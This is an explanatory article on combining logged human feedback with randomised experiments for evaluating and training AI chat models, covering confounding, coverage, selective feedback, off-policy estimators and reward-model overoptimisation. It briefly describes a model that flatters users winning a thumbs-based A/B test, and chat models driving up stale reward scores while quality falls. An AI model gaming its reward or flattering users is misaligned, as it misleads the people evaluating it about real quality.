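# Combining logged human feedback with randomised experiments

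## What feedback logs record and what an experiment adds

A *feedback log* records the prompts people gave an AI model, the model's answers, and how people reacted to those answers. The reaction may be a thumbs-up, a choice between two drafts, or a rating from a paid annotator. Companies that run AI models keep large feedback logs, which they use to judge whether a new model is better than the current one and to train the next one. Most entries come from ordinary use and cost little to collect, but the company usually did not control who asked, which model they picked, or who reacted.

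In a *randomised experiment*, or A/B test, chance rather than the user decides which model or answer each person sees. Experiments cost more than logs and are usually much smaller. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, has methods for combining the two kinds of data. Most of these methods come from medicine, economics and education, and researchers have only recently applied them to chatbots.

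In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for acting. The *logging policy* is the model, or the rule for choosing among models, that produced the answers in the log. The *target policy* is the new model whose performance someone wants to estimate or improve. The company nearly always wants to know about the target policy, but its log records reactions to the logging policy's answers.

### Ways of gathering feedback

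The standard format for training data is the paired comparison, which Lambert describes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. Annotators can mark a tie on a five-point scale but must choose an answer on an eight-point one. Developers often discard the grades before training and keep only which answer won. Collecting these comparisons is expensive, and Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a small contract.

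Users also make such comparisons without being paid. Some chat products occasionally show users two drafts and let them choose the better one, and visitors to the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) vote between answers from two anonymous models.

More often a user sees one answer and may or may not react to it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists the signals a company might record: thumbs, a heart emoji, whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message, and whether the user comes back the following day. Explicit reactions are rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. About 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns (0.6%) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The public could rate answers in the same way on an earlier chatbot's website,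 and users rated around 7% of turns, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

Users' follow-up messages are more plentiful, but the feedback in them is mostly negative. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% of the follow-up messages contained no explicit feedback and 17% contained negative feedback, which leaves about 1% for praise. Nam and colleagues found a similar imbalance among Google's developers and suggest that it arises because users have to complain to get a better answer but don't need to say thank you.

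### From comparisons to a reward model

A *reward model* is a model that developers train on human feedback to predict how people would rate an answer. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between pairs. Each item *i* has a positive strength *p*ᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* is

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

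A neural network naturally outputs a number of any sign, so developers write each strength as *p*ᵢ = exp(*r*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is an unrestricted score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(*r*ᵢ) gives

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ))) = σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means that the judge picks the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 1.39 means 80%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so comparisons fix only the differences between scores.

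To fit the model, developers adjust its parameters θ so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₀, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(*r*_θ(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*_θ(*x*, *y*₀))

The loss on an example is 0.22 if the current scores give the annotator's choice a probability of 80%, and 1.61 if they give it 20%. In the second case, fitting raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

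The fitted scores then stand in for human judges while developers train the chat model itself. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, writes the objective as the average score of the new model's answers minus a penalty:

J(π) = E[*r*_θ(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly training penalises that difference.

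Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". More importantly here, the loss contains no term for how a pair of answers came to be compared or who compared them. The scores fit the choices that people in the log made on the prompts and answers recorded there. Training then moves the chat model toward whatever scores highest, including any pattern that held only in the log.

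### Potential outcomes and two assistants

Suppose a company offers two assistants, A and B, and wants to know which satisfies more of its users. Each user has two *potential outcomes*: Y(A), whether A would satisfy them, and Y(B), whether B would. The company sees only the outcome for the assistant the user used, so it can't compute the effect of choosing A over B for any single user.

Average effects are easier to estimate than individual ones. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates this with an imaginary table of 20 relatives of Zeus, which lists whether each would die with and without a heart transplant. Ten would die if everyone received the transplant, and ten would die if no one did. The average effect is therefore zero, although the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. A real dataset would contain only one of the two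 outcomes for each relative. A randomised trial could still estimate the average effect, but it would not show which relatives the transplant would kill or save.

The notation also requires a careful definition of "A". In the textbook's example, if heart surgeons differ in skill, "the effect of a transplant" is ambiguous unless the surgeon is specified. Likewise, if the company updated assistant A halfway through the log, the log mixes reactions to two versions of the assistant.

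In a numerical example with the two assistants, half of the users are experts and half are novices. Experts are harder to please and mostly choose B.

| | Satisfied with A | Satisfied with B | Choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (half of users) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Novices (half of users) | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| **Average in the log** | 76% | 74% | |
| **Average under random assignment** | 70% | 80% | |

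B scores 10 points higher than A among both experts and novices, but A has the higher average in the log because more of its users are novices, and both assistants score higher with novices. Four fifths of A's users are novices, so its average is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 80 = 76. Four fifths of B's users are experts, so its average is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 74. When users are assigned to an assistant at random, both assistants get the same even mix of experts and novices, and the averages are 70 for A and 80 for B.

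### Confounding: who chose the model, and who wrote the prompt

Statisticians call this *confounding*, meaning that a common cause, here expertise, affects both which answer a person gets and how that person rates it. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives a more realistic example, in which a reader who likes concise prose picks a model known for concision and then rates its summaries highly. The rating partly reflects the reader's taste.

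If the company had recorded who was an expert, it could correct the bias. It would compare A with B separately among experts and novices, then average the two groups in their true proportions, which gives 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 = 70 for A and 80 for B. It could get the same result by weighting each verdict by the inverse of its *propensity*, the probability that a given answer was shown (or, in other settings, that a given reaction was recorded). An expert's propensity to see B is 0.8 and a novice's is 0.2, so a novice's verdict on B should count four times as much as an expert's. Importance weighting applies the same idea, reweighting logged answers by how much likelier the target policy is to give them than the logging policy was. Both corrections require data on the confounder, and companies rarely record users' expertise, patience or taste.

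Confounding can enter through the prompt even if users don't choose the model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and the two answers together as the "treatment" and the recorded preference as the outcome. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model fitted to those choices may then score jargon highly for all users. An A/B test between assistants does not remove this problem, because it randomises the assistant but users still write the prompts. The test compares the two assistants fairly, but the effect of jargon is still confounded with users' expertise.

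Different logs also record different groups of people. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares WildChat, whose users got free access and brought everyday tasks, with a collection from Chatbot Arena, whose users came to test models. The Arena conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. Applying a finding from one population to the other, which is called *transport*, requires further assumptions about how the two differ.

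### Coverage: answers the old model never gave

Suppose a third assistant, C, asks a clarifying question before it answers. If A and B never did this, the log contains no reactions to it, however many entries it has. A reward model will still score C's answers, but those scores are extrapolations. *Coverage* is the extent to which a log contains the kinds of answers the target policy gives. Statisticians also call it "overlap" or "positivity".

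A log can also lack feedback on an option from one group of people. If every expert had chosen B, the log would contain no expert feedback on A, and recording who was an expert would not supply it.

Strict coverage is not achievable with free text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that a dataset holds a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and answers, and that often only one person has judged each one. They propose a weaker condition, that the log should contain every combination of the features people respond to, such as tone, length or correctness. This is still hard to meet. If questions about work always get formal answers, analysts cannot tell from the log whether people liked the formality or the topic. The condition also assumes that the relevant features are few enough to list or learn. This is plausible when people respond to length, but much less so when they respond to whatever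 makes an explanation clear to them.

In practice, developers respond by continuing to collect feedback. Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that comparisons help most when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, but notes that there is little public evidence for it. An experiment that includes C as one of its arms resolves the question for C, but the next candidate needs another experiment.

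### Selection into feedback: who reacted

Every user in the example so far has given a verdict, but in practice almost none do, and those who do are unusual. *Selection into feedback* means that the people or answers with a recorded reaction differ from those without one.

Random assignment does not correct the bias that arises when satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates. Suppose an experiment assigns users to assistant A or B at random, 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, and 5% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. If 80% of B's users are satisfied, 0.8% of its users click thumbs-up and 1.0% click thumbs-down, so 44% of its clicks are positive. For A, the figure is 32%. Both figures are far below the true satisfaction rates, but they rank the assistants correctly because the click rates are the same for both. If B's failures were more annoying and 10% of its dissatisfied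 users clicked thumbs-down, its figure would drop to 29% and B would appear worse than A.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. The size of that gap depends on the correction being right. For their own test, they took a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated users who reacted selectively. As they varied the strength of the selection, the plain average of the feedback missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that started with only vague assumptions about response rates missed by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough prior knowledge of how often people click each button reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

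The vague models failed because the company observes only two numbers for assistant B, 0.8% thumbs-up and 1.0% thumbs-down, but there are three unknowns: the true share of satisfied users, and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. A satisfaction rate of 80% with response rates of 1% and 5% fits the two numbers exactly, and so does a satisfaction rate of 50% with response rates of 1.6% and 2%. Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can get the prior knowledge they add from any feedback channel, which seems too generous. Click counts fit both possibilities, so the prior must also include a judgement about how much more likely dissatisfied users are to click. A small trial is a more direct remedy, because researchers can ask all the participants what they thought and follow up with those who do not reply.

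### The wrong outcome

A log free of these problems could still record something other than what the company cares about. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be pleased with code that is subtly wrong, or frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand. *WildReward* describes users who give negative feedback when a model rightly refuses a sensitive request. *BlenderBot 3* reports that crowdworkers who re-judged chatbot turns rated by members of the public agreed with 79% of the dislikes and only 70% of the likes. The crowdworkers may have been wrong in some of those cases, but two groups that disagree this often cannot both be measuring quality accurately.

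An A/B test is only as useful as the outcome it measures. If the company randomises assistants and counts thumbs, it learns how the assistant affects thumbs. A model that flatters its users could win such a test even if the test was run correctly. The company can instead use the trial to collect an outcome that takes more work to measure, such as whether the code ran or whether a specialist found the advice sound. This is practical for a few hundred people but not for the whole log.

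### Identification and estimation

These examples involve two kinds of ignorance, one about identification and one about estimation. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, under stated assumptions. *Estimation* means approximating an identified quantity from finite data. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) makes this distinction and adds that even when the data don't identify a single value, they may still confine the answer to a range.

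The range can be very wide. In the log where everyone gives a verdict but no one recorded expertise, half of the users chose B, and 74% of them were satisfied. The log doesn't record what the other half would have thought of B. *A general theory of identification* (2020) splits the average causal effect in this way, into a part that the data determine and a part about which they give no information. If none of the people who chose A would have liked B, B's overall rate would be 37%; if all of them would have, it would be 87%. For A the limits are 38% and 88%. The advantage of B over A therefore lies between −51 and +49 points, and a larger log would not narrow this range.

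The naive comparison is precise, but it estimates the wrong quantity. With 100,000 users on each side, the log's 2-point lead for A has a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of about 0.2 points.

The trial has the opposite trouble. Random assignment identifies the 10-point advantage of B, but with 200 users per arm the standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.043

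or 4.3 points. A trial that happened to find exactly 10 points would report a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 18.4. More than a third of such trials would fail to rule out, at the usual 95% level, that the assistants are equally good. Bringing the standard error down to 1 point would take about 3,700 users per arm. Companies hesitate to run trials on that scale for every candidate, Jin and Syrgkanis observe, because overriding people's choice of model disrupts their work.

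Analysts therefore want to use the log as well. Hünermund and Bareinboim, in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, use the term *data fusion* for answering one causal question from several datasets with different biases. Their procedure takes the question, a model of what causes what, and a list of the available data, and checks whether the answer can be worked out from them. If it can't, the analyst can make more assumptions, collect more data, or accept a range of possible answers.

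In the example, we can assume more by recording expertise in the log and supposing that nothing else affects both the choice of assistant and the verdict. Adjusting the log for expertise then gives the correct 10 points, with a standard error of about 0.2, roughly one-twentieth of the trial's. We cannot confirm the assumption from the log, but we can test it roughly against the trial. An adjusted figure of −5 points, for example, would fall well outside the trial's interval and show that some other common cause was still affecting both the choice and the verdict.

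## Judging a new model from rankings of an old model's answers

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a target policy, here a new model, would perform from a log that an older model produced. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies this for ranked lists. For each prompt, the old model produces a few answers in its own order, and a person reorders them by preference. Bhargava and colleagues want to estimate how often the new model's first answer would be the person's favourite, without asking anyone to rank the new model's lists.

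Because the log came from the old model rather than the new one, they can't simply count the matches. They use three standard estimators from causal inference to correct for the difference.

### Predicting, reweighting, or both

The estimators are easier to follow with single answers than with lists. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one short and one detailed. The old model gives the short answer 80% of the time and the new model gives it 30% of the time. Users like the short answer 50% of the time and the detailed one 80% of the time. The new model's true approval rate is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 80 = 71%, against 56% for the old model. Ignoring chance error, a log of 1,000 answers from the old model contains 800 short answers with 400 likes and 200 detailed answers with 160 likes.

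The *direct method* trains a model r̂ to predict people's reactions, then averages its predictions over the answers the new model would give:

V_DM = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σ_y π(*y* | *xᵢ*) · r̂(*xᵢ*, *y*)

Here π is the new model and the *xᵢ* are the logged prompts. If r̂ correctly predicts 80% approval for detailed answers and 50% for the others, the estimate is 71%, which is correct. If r̂ underrates detailed answers and predicts only 60% approval for them, the estimate is 57%.

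*Inverse propensity* weighting makes no predictions. It multiplies each logged reaction *rᵢ* by its importance weight *wᵢ* (π₀ is the old model):

V_IPS = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *wᵢ* · *rᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = π(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / π₀(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

Short answers get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and detailed ones 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, so the estimate is (0.375 × 400 + 3.5 × 160) / 1,000 = 71%. An answer enters the log with probability π₀, and weighting it by π/π₀ gives π₀ × π/π₀ = π, so it counts as often as the new model would give it, provided that the old model sometimes gave it. The method fails if the propensities are wrong. An analyst who believed that the old model gave each answer half the time would use weights of 0.6 and 1.4 and get 46.4%.

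The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the direct method and adds a weighted average of the prediction errors in the log:

V_DR = V_DM + (1/*n*) Σᵢ *wᵢ* · (*rᵢ* − r̂(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*))

With the faulty predictions, detailed answers do 20 points better in the log than r̂ predicted. They make up a fifth of the log and have a weight of 3.5, so the correction is 0.2 × 3.5 × 20 = 14 points, which raises the estimate from 57% to 71%. With good predictions and faulty weights, the prediction errors average zero, so the correction also averages zero.

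| Estimate of the new model's approval (truth: 71%) | Both right | Predictions wrong | Propensities wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 71% | 57% | 71% | 57% |
| Inverse propensity | 71% | 71% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Doubly robust | 71% | 71% | 71% | 62.6% |

The algebra behind the table is short. For one prompt, if the analyst uses weights ŵ, the doubly robust estimator's average error is

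Σ_y [π₀(*y*) · ŵ(*y*) − π(*y*)] × [*r*(*y*) − r̂(*y*)]

where *r*(*y*) is the true approval of answer *y*. Correct weights make the left bracket zero, and correct predictions make the right bracket zero. When both are wrong, the errors multiply. In the example, the detailed answer contributes (0.2 × 1.4 − 0.7) × 20 = −8.4 points. That happens to be a smaller error than either simpler method makes, but nothing guarantees it. If the analyst had given detailed answers a weight of 10, the doubly robust estimate would have been 26 points too high.

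### Ranked lists

Bhargava and colleagues apply the same three formulas to whole lists. They assume each prompt has a pool of *L* possible answers, from which a model draws *K* one at a time without replacement. A list scores 1 if its first answer is the person's favourite and 0 otherwise. For the direct method, they fit the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. Under this model, the probability that a person likes one answer best is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the list.

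Weighting ordered lists is wasteful, because seven answers have 5,040 possible orders and the two models may give the same order very different probabilities. Bhargava and colleagues avoid much of this waste by assuming that a person's favourite depends on which answers are in the list but not on their order. Suppose a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b*, and the new model gives *a* a probability of 0.6 and *b* 0.2. Given that pair, the new model would put *a* first 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the time. The entry therefore scores 0.75 whichever order the old model used, and only the set of answers needs a weight. If people rank the whole pool, both models always show the same set and every weight is 1. The assumption fails if raters tend to favour whatever they read first.

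The estimated quantity compares a model's answers only with the same model's other answers to that prompt. With lists of two, a model scores 50% whether its two answers are equally good or equally bad. The list must cover the whole pool for a high score to mean that the model's first answer is the best available.

Bhargava and colleagues ran simulations with pools of seven answers, in which they knew each new policy's true value and could measure the estimators' errors. When the reward model had the right form, the set-based doubly robust estimator had the smallest error, followed by the ordinary doubly robust estimator. When they added noise to the reward model's features, the direct method became less accurate than the weighting methods, while the doubly robust estimators were affected less. The set-based doubly robust estimator was also always among the best at putting policies in the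 right order, which may be all a company needs when choosing between candidates.

Their test with language models used 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven stored answers to each prompt. They treated Microsoft's Phi-3 as the old model and evaluated mixtures ranging from pure Phi-3 to pure Llama 3, Meta's model. For lists longer than two, set-based inverse propensity weighting had the smallest error, followed by the two doubly robust estimators. Ordinary inverse propensity weighting did worst at every length. The direct method did well on pairs, but only because the true values were mostly near 50%, so a constant guess of 50% was hard to beat.

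In this test, Phi-3 and Llama 3 only supplied probabilities for seven answers that other models had written. Bhargava and colleagues rescaled those probabilities to add up to 1. A deployed model can produce vastly more than seven answers, and the weights are then much less reliable.

### Weights that multiply across tokens

Propensities are unusually easy to obtain for language models. Analysts of medical records have to estimate how likely a doctor was to prescribe a drug, and may never learn what the doctor noticed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these probabilities, so a company that has kept the old model, its full input and its sampling settings can calculate the propensity exactly.

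Outsiders often can't calculate an answer's propensity because many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities. Even inside a company, a log may mix answers from several models, and the propensity then also depends on how often each model received that prompt.

The same multiplication makes the weights unstable. If the new model gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and that one answer could outweigh everything else in the log. If every probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004.

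In real text the ratios go up and down and partly cancel, so the damage depends on how much the models differ. As a rule of thumb, *n* weighted entries carry about as much information as *n* / E[*w*²] unweighted ones. Suppose each token's ratio is 1.05 or 0.95 with equal chance, independently of the others. A log of 100,000 answers is worth about 61,000 answers from the new model. If the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, the log is worth only about 39 answers. Weighting whole answers may therefore work for a light update of the same model, but it is close to useless for comparing two unrelated models.

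A doubly robust estimator has the same problem. The enormous weights are so rare that a typical log contains none, and nearly all the weights in it are close to zero. The correction is then close to zero too, so the estimate is nearly the same as the direct method's prediction, including its errors. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove a version of this result in *OTROPE*. They also show that the estimator's variance is large, because a log occasionally does include an enormous weight.

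### Clipping and similar answers

The usual remedy is *clipping*, replacing any weight above a chosen ceiling with the ceiling. This limits each entry's influence but biases the estimate. In the example with short and detailed answers, a ceiling of 2 would reduce the detailed answer's weight from 3.5 to 2 and the inverse propensity estimate from 71% to 47%. The doubly robust estimate with faulty predictions would fall less, to 65%, because clipping affects only the correction. A low ceiling gives a stable estimate that may be far from the truth, and there is little in the log to help choose the ceiling.

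Another remedy uses the meaning of the answers, because two models may often make the same point without ever writing the same 200 tokens. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to improve the instructions a company adds to a fixed language model. The system picks one of many candidate prompts for each user, the model writes a sentence, and the user clicks or doesn't. The log shows the reaction to the chosen prompt only. With 1,000 candidates, the old system will have used many of them rarely or never.

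Ordinary weighting compares how often the old and new systems choose a given prompt. Kiyohara and colleagues instead compare how often the systems produce a sentence similar to the logged one, counting closer sentences more heavily. A click on one film description then provides evidence about every prompt that leads to similar descriptions. The range of sentences that count as similar is adjustable. Widening it makes the weights more even, which reduces variance, but adds bias because the method treats sentences that users would rate differently as if they were the same.

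In a synthetic test with 1,000 prompts, the method learned a better rule from 500 log entries than its competitors did from 8,000. A more realistic test used MovieLens, a public collection of 10 million film ratings. The system chose a keyword to steer the description of a film, and a model trained on the ratings stood in for the users. After training on 50,000 log entries, the method improved on descriptions written without a keyword by about five times as much as the other methods did on average. The result shows that similarity helps when reactions vary smoothly with a sentence's meaning, as they probably did for this simulated audience. Real readers may react strongly to one wrong fact in an otherwise identical sentence.

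Xiang and colleagues apply a related idea to evaluation. AI judges supply the predictions, and weighted human labels correct them. To choose the weights, the method converts answers into points in a space where similar texts lie close together, then weights the old answers so that, as a group, they resemble the new model's answers as closely as possible. The weights must add up to 1, so they cannot all shrink to zero and remove the correction.

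Xiang and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena on other models' answers to estimate how often GPT-4 would beat a pool of opponents. When the AI judges decided by majority, the new method missed the true win rate by 2.9 percentage points and a standard doubly robust estimator missed by 13.0. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 1.3 and 9.3 points. The standard estimator was at a disadvantage because token probabilities were unavailable and a classifier had to estimate the weights. The results also depended heavily on the choice of text representation. With one based on word counts, the new method's error for GPT-4 rose to 11.4 points, slightly worse than the standard estimator's 10.5. Xiang and colleagues call their method reasonably robust to this choice. It did beat the standard estimator in most of their comparisons, but a nearly fourfold increase in error is serious for a company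 that has no true win rate to check against.

When an AI agent takes many actions in a row, the weights multiply across steps as well as tokens. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the weights with a simulator, trained on old logs, in which the new agent can act. This removes the variance caused by the weights but has the direct method's weakness, because the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator's predictions about actions the old agent did not take.

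### Training on a doubly robust estimate

An estimate of a model's quality can also be a target for training. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, start with pairs of answers from an old "reference" model and a record of which answer in each pair a person preferred. They estimate the probability that a person would prefer the new model's answer to the reference model's, so 50% means no improvement. This measure compares the new model with the old, unlike the one Bhargava and colleagues use.

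The method needs a preference model ĝ(*x*, *y*, *y*′), which predicts how often people prefer *y* to *y*′, and an estimate of the reference model's probabilities. For each logged pair *y*₁ and *y*₂, the new model writes a fresh answer *y*\*, and the pair contributes

½ [ĝ(*x*, *y*\*, *y*₁) + ĝ(*x*, *y*\*, *y*₂)] + ½ (*w*₁ − *w*₂) · (*Z* − ĝ(*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂))

where *Z* is 1 if the person preferred *y*₁ and 0 otherwise. The first half predicts how the fresh answer would fare against each logged one. The second half corrects the prediction with the recorded choice. If people choose *y*₁ more often than ĝ predicted, and the new model is more inclined than the old one to write *y*₁ rather than *y*₂, the estimate goes up. Training maximises the average of this quantity minus the usual KL penalty.

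Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the truth as the log grows if either the preference model or the reference probabilities are right. Similarly, their training guarantee bounds how far the trained model can fall short of the best one available, and the bound contains the product of the errors in the preference model and the reference probabilities.

They compare this with two standard training methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains against a separate reward model, and its upper limit includes that model's error. DPO (direct preference optimisation) has no separate reward model and infers rewards from how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Its upper limit includes the error in the reference probabilities. If both errors were 0.1, their product would be 0.01, but the limits have unknown constants, so they do not prove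 that the new method beats PPO or DPO in any given case. The proofs also assume a ceiling on the importance weights and treat it as a fixed constant, which is a generous assumption when one answer can have a weight of 17,000.

To test the estimator, Xu and colleagues had a small model complete film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to simulate people's preferences. The true preference for the new model was 68.1%. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its output with random numbers, and the reference probabilities by taking them from a model without the relevant training. When they spoiled only one of the two, the error still shrank substantially with more data, but when they spoiled both, it was much larger and barely improved beyond 800 pairs.

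They then trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on two public sets of human comparisons and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, both versions of their method clearly beat PPO and DPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, the version with a more general preference model did best. The version with the same Bradley–Terry reward model as PPO won 57% of comparisons against PPO and roughly tied with DPO.

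Xu and colleagues' slides, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, compare their method with further alternatives. On the dialogue task, their method scored 86.4% on an automated benchmark that adjusts for answer length. DPO scored 83.9%, and Dr. DPO, a variant designed to tolerate noisy labels, scored 92.2%. On the summaries, their method beat Dr. DPO 72.5% of the time. Double robustness seems to help, but Dr. DPO's higher score on dialogue shows that it is not the only thing that matters. The judge's instructions for the summaries also favoured shorter ones, so part of the method's advantage there may reflect length.

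It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from importance weighting. During training, Xu and colleagues clip the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5. A summary of the maximum length, 128 tokens, reaches the upper limit once its tokens are on average only 0.7% likelier under the new model. For most answers whose probabilities differ noticeably between the models, the clipped weight therefore mainly shows which model is likelier to produce the answer, not by how much. The guarantee applies to the unclipped weights. Clipping may well be the right choice in practice, but it means the experiments support the usefulness of the training method more than they support the theorem. A preference model fitted to old answers can also become less reliable as training changes what the new model writes, and neither clipping nor the proof addresses this.

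### Ratings that are confounded

All these weighting methods assume that ratings are unconfounded given the prompt. That is, among people who sent the same prompt, those who got the short answer must be just as easy to please as those who got the detailed one.

When a single model serves everyone, its own randomness can make this true, because the model draws its answer by chance and the log therefore contains a small randomised experiment for each prompt. This holds only if the log includes everything that influenced the model. Suppose an assistant remembers which users are programmers and gives them more detailed answers, and programmers also like detail more than other users do. If the log contains only the latest prompt, the user's profession is a confounder, even though the model drew every answer at random.

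The assumption is hard to defend if users choose the model themselves, as in Jin and Syrgkanis's setting. In the earlier example with experts and novices, 74% of the users who chose assistant B were satisfied, but 80% of all users would be. An analyst who has no record of expertise gets 74% from the direct method. Inverse propensity weighting also gives 74%, because half of all users chose B and so each B user gets the same weight, 1/0.5 = 2. The doubly robust estimator adds a correction of zero to the direct estimate, so it gives 74% too. For A, all three methods give 76%, the rate in the log, so they all wrongly rank A above B.

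Double robustness doesn't help here, because the error comes from a variable missing from both the predictions and the propensities. The predictions still match the satisfaction rates in the log exactly, and the propensities match the recorded choices.

The experiments described above could hardly have revealed this weakness. Xu and colleagues judged film reviews with a sentiment classifier, which applied the same standard to every pair. Kiyohara and colleagues simulated users who differed from one another, but the analyst saw the same user features as the system that chose the prompts. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) used ratings from patients and students, and warned that such ratings depend on factors that are hard to record, such as how active a patient was that day. Such a factor biases the estimate only if it also influences which treatment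 or answer the person receives.

A company can check part of the assumption from its log. If one model served everyone, new and long-standing users who sent the same prompt should have received the detailed answer equally often, apart from chance. A clear difference would mean that something outside the recorded prompt had influenced the answers. The check covers only traits that the company recorded, so it could miss expertise. A better test is to take a model that has already been through a randomised trial, estimate its approval from older logs, and compare the estimate with the trial result. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the cause may be confounding, bad weights or a difference in who left ratings. The company would have to investigate each before relying on the log for the next model.

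## When training moves the model away from the logged answers

In off-policy evaluation, analysts estimate the quality of a fixed new model, whereas training changes the model with every update. In the standard procedure, developers fit a reward model once to comparisons of the starting model's answers, then train the chat model against it with PPO. After many updates, the chat model's answers may be quite unlike those in the log, but the same reward model still scores them.

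A reward model is *stale* when it predicts people's choices well for the starting model's answers but poorly for the current model's. Its scores then keep rising while quality, as people would judge it, stalls or falls. This problem is known as *overoptimisation*.

### Why an old reward model misleads

A reward model can become stale even if people's tastes stay the same. Someone who prefers one answer to another should prefer it whichever model wrote the two. But a reward model too simple to fit every answer can fit some better only by fitting others worse, and the best balance depends on which answers are common.

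Suppose a reward model looks only at length and adds a fixed amount *b* to the score for every extra 100 words. People prefer 200-word answers to 100-word answers 80% of the time, but prefer 300-word answers to 400-word answers 80% of the time. In the log, 90% of the pairs compare 100 words with 200, and 10% compare 300 with 400. The longer answer therefore wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the comparisons, and fitting gives *b* = log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. Training against this reward model makes the answers longer, until 90% of the current model's pairs compare 300 words with 400. The reward model still favours the longer answer, though people now usually prefer the shorter one.

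Importance weights can correct this. Pairs of long answers get a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and pairs of short answers get 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The longer answer then wins only 26% of the weighted comparisons, so *b* becomes −1.05. The new reward model is wrong about 100-word and 200-word answers, but the current model rarely writes those.

A reward model that could fit a curve instead of a straight line would get both kinds of pair right without reweighting. With enough data, reweighting helps only if the reward model is too simple to describe people's preferences everywhere.

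### Refitting the reward model without new labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build this correction into training. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Have the starting model π₀ write pairs of answers, and record which answer in each pair the labeller prefers.
2. Fit a reward model to these comparisons in the usual way.
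3. Train the chat model against it with PPO for a while (100,000 generated answers in the main experiments). Call the result π.
4. For every logged pair, calculate how much likelier π is to write those two answers than π₀ was.
5. Refit the reward model to the same comparisons, multiplying each one's loss by its weight.
6. Make π the new reference for the KL penalty, reset the parts of PPO that depended on the old reward model, and return to step 3.

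The number of reward models used is *m*, so *m* = 3 means two refits. For a prompt *x* with chosen answer *y*₁ and rejected answer *y*₀, the weight is

*w* = [π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] × [π(*y*₀ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₀ | *x*)]

The probability that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₀ cancels because it is the same whichever model wrote the answers. The KL penalty is meant to keep the chat model near answers that the reward model can score accurately. After a refit, those should be the current model's answers rather than the starting model's, which is the reason for step 6.

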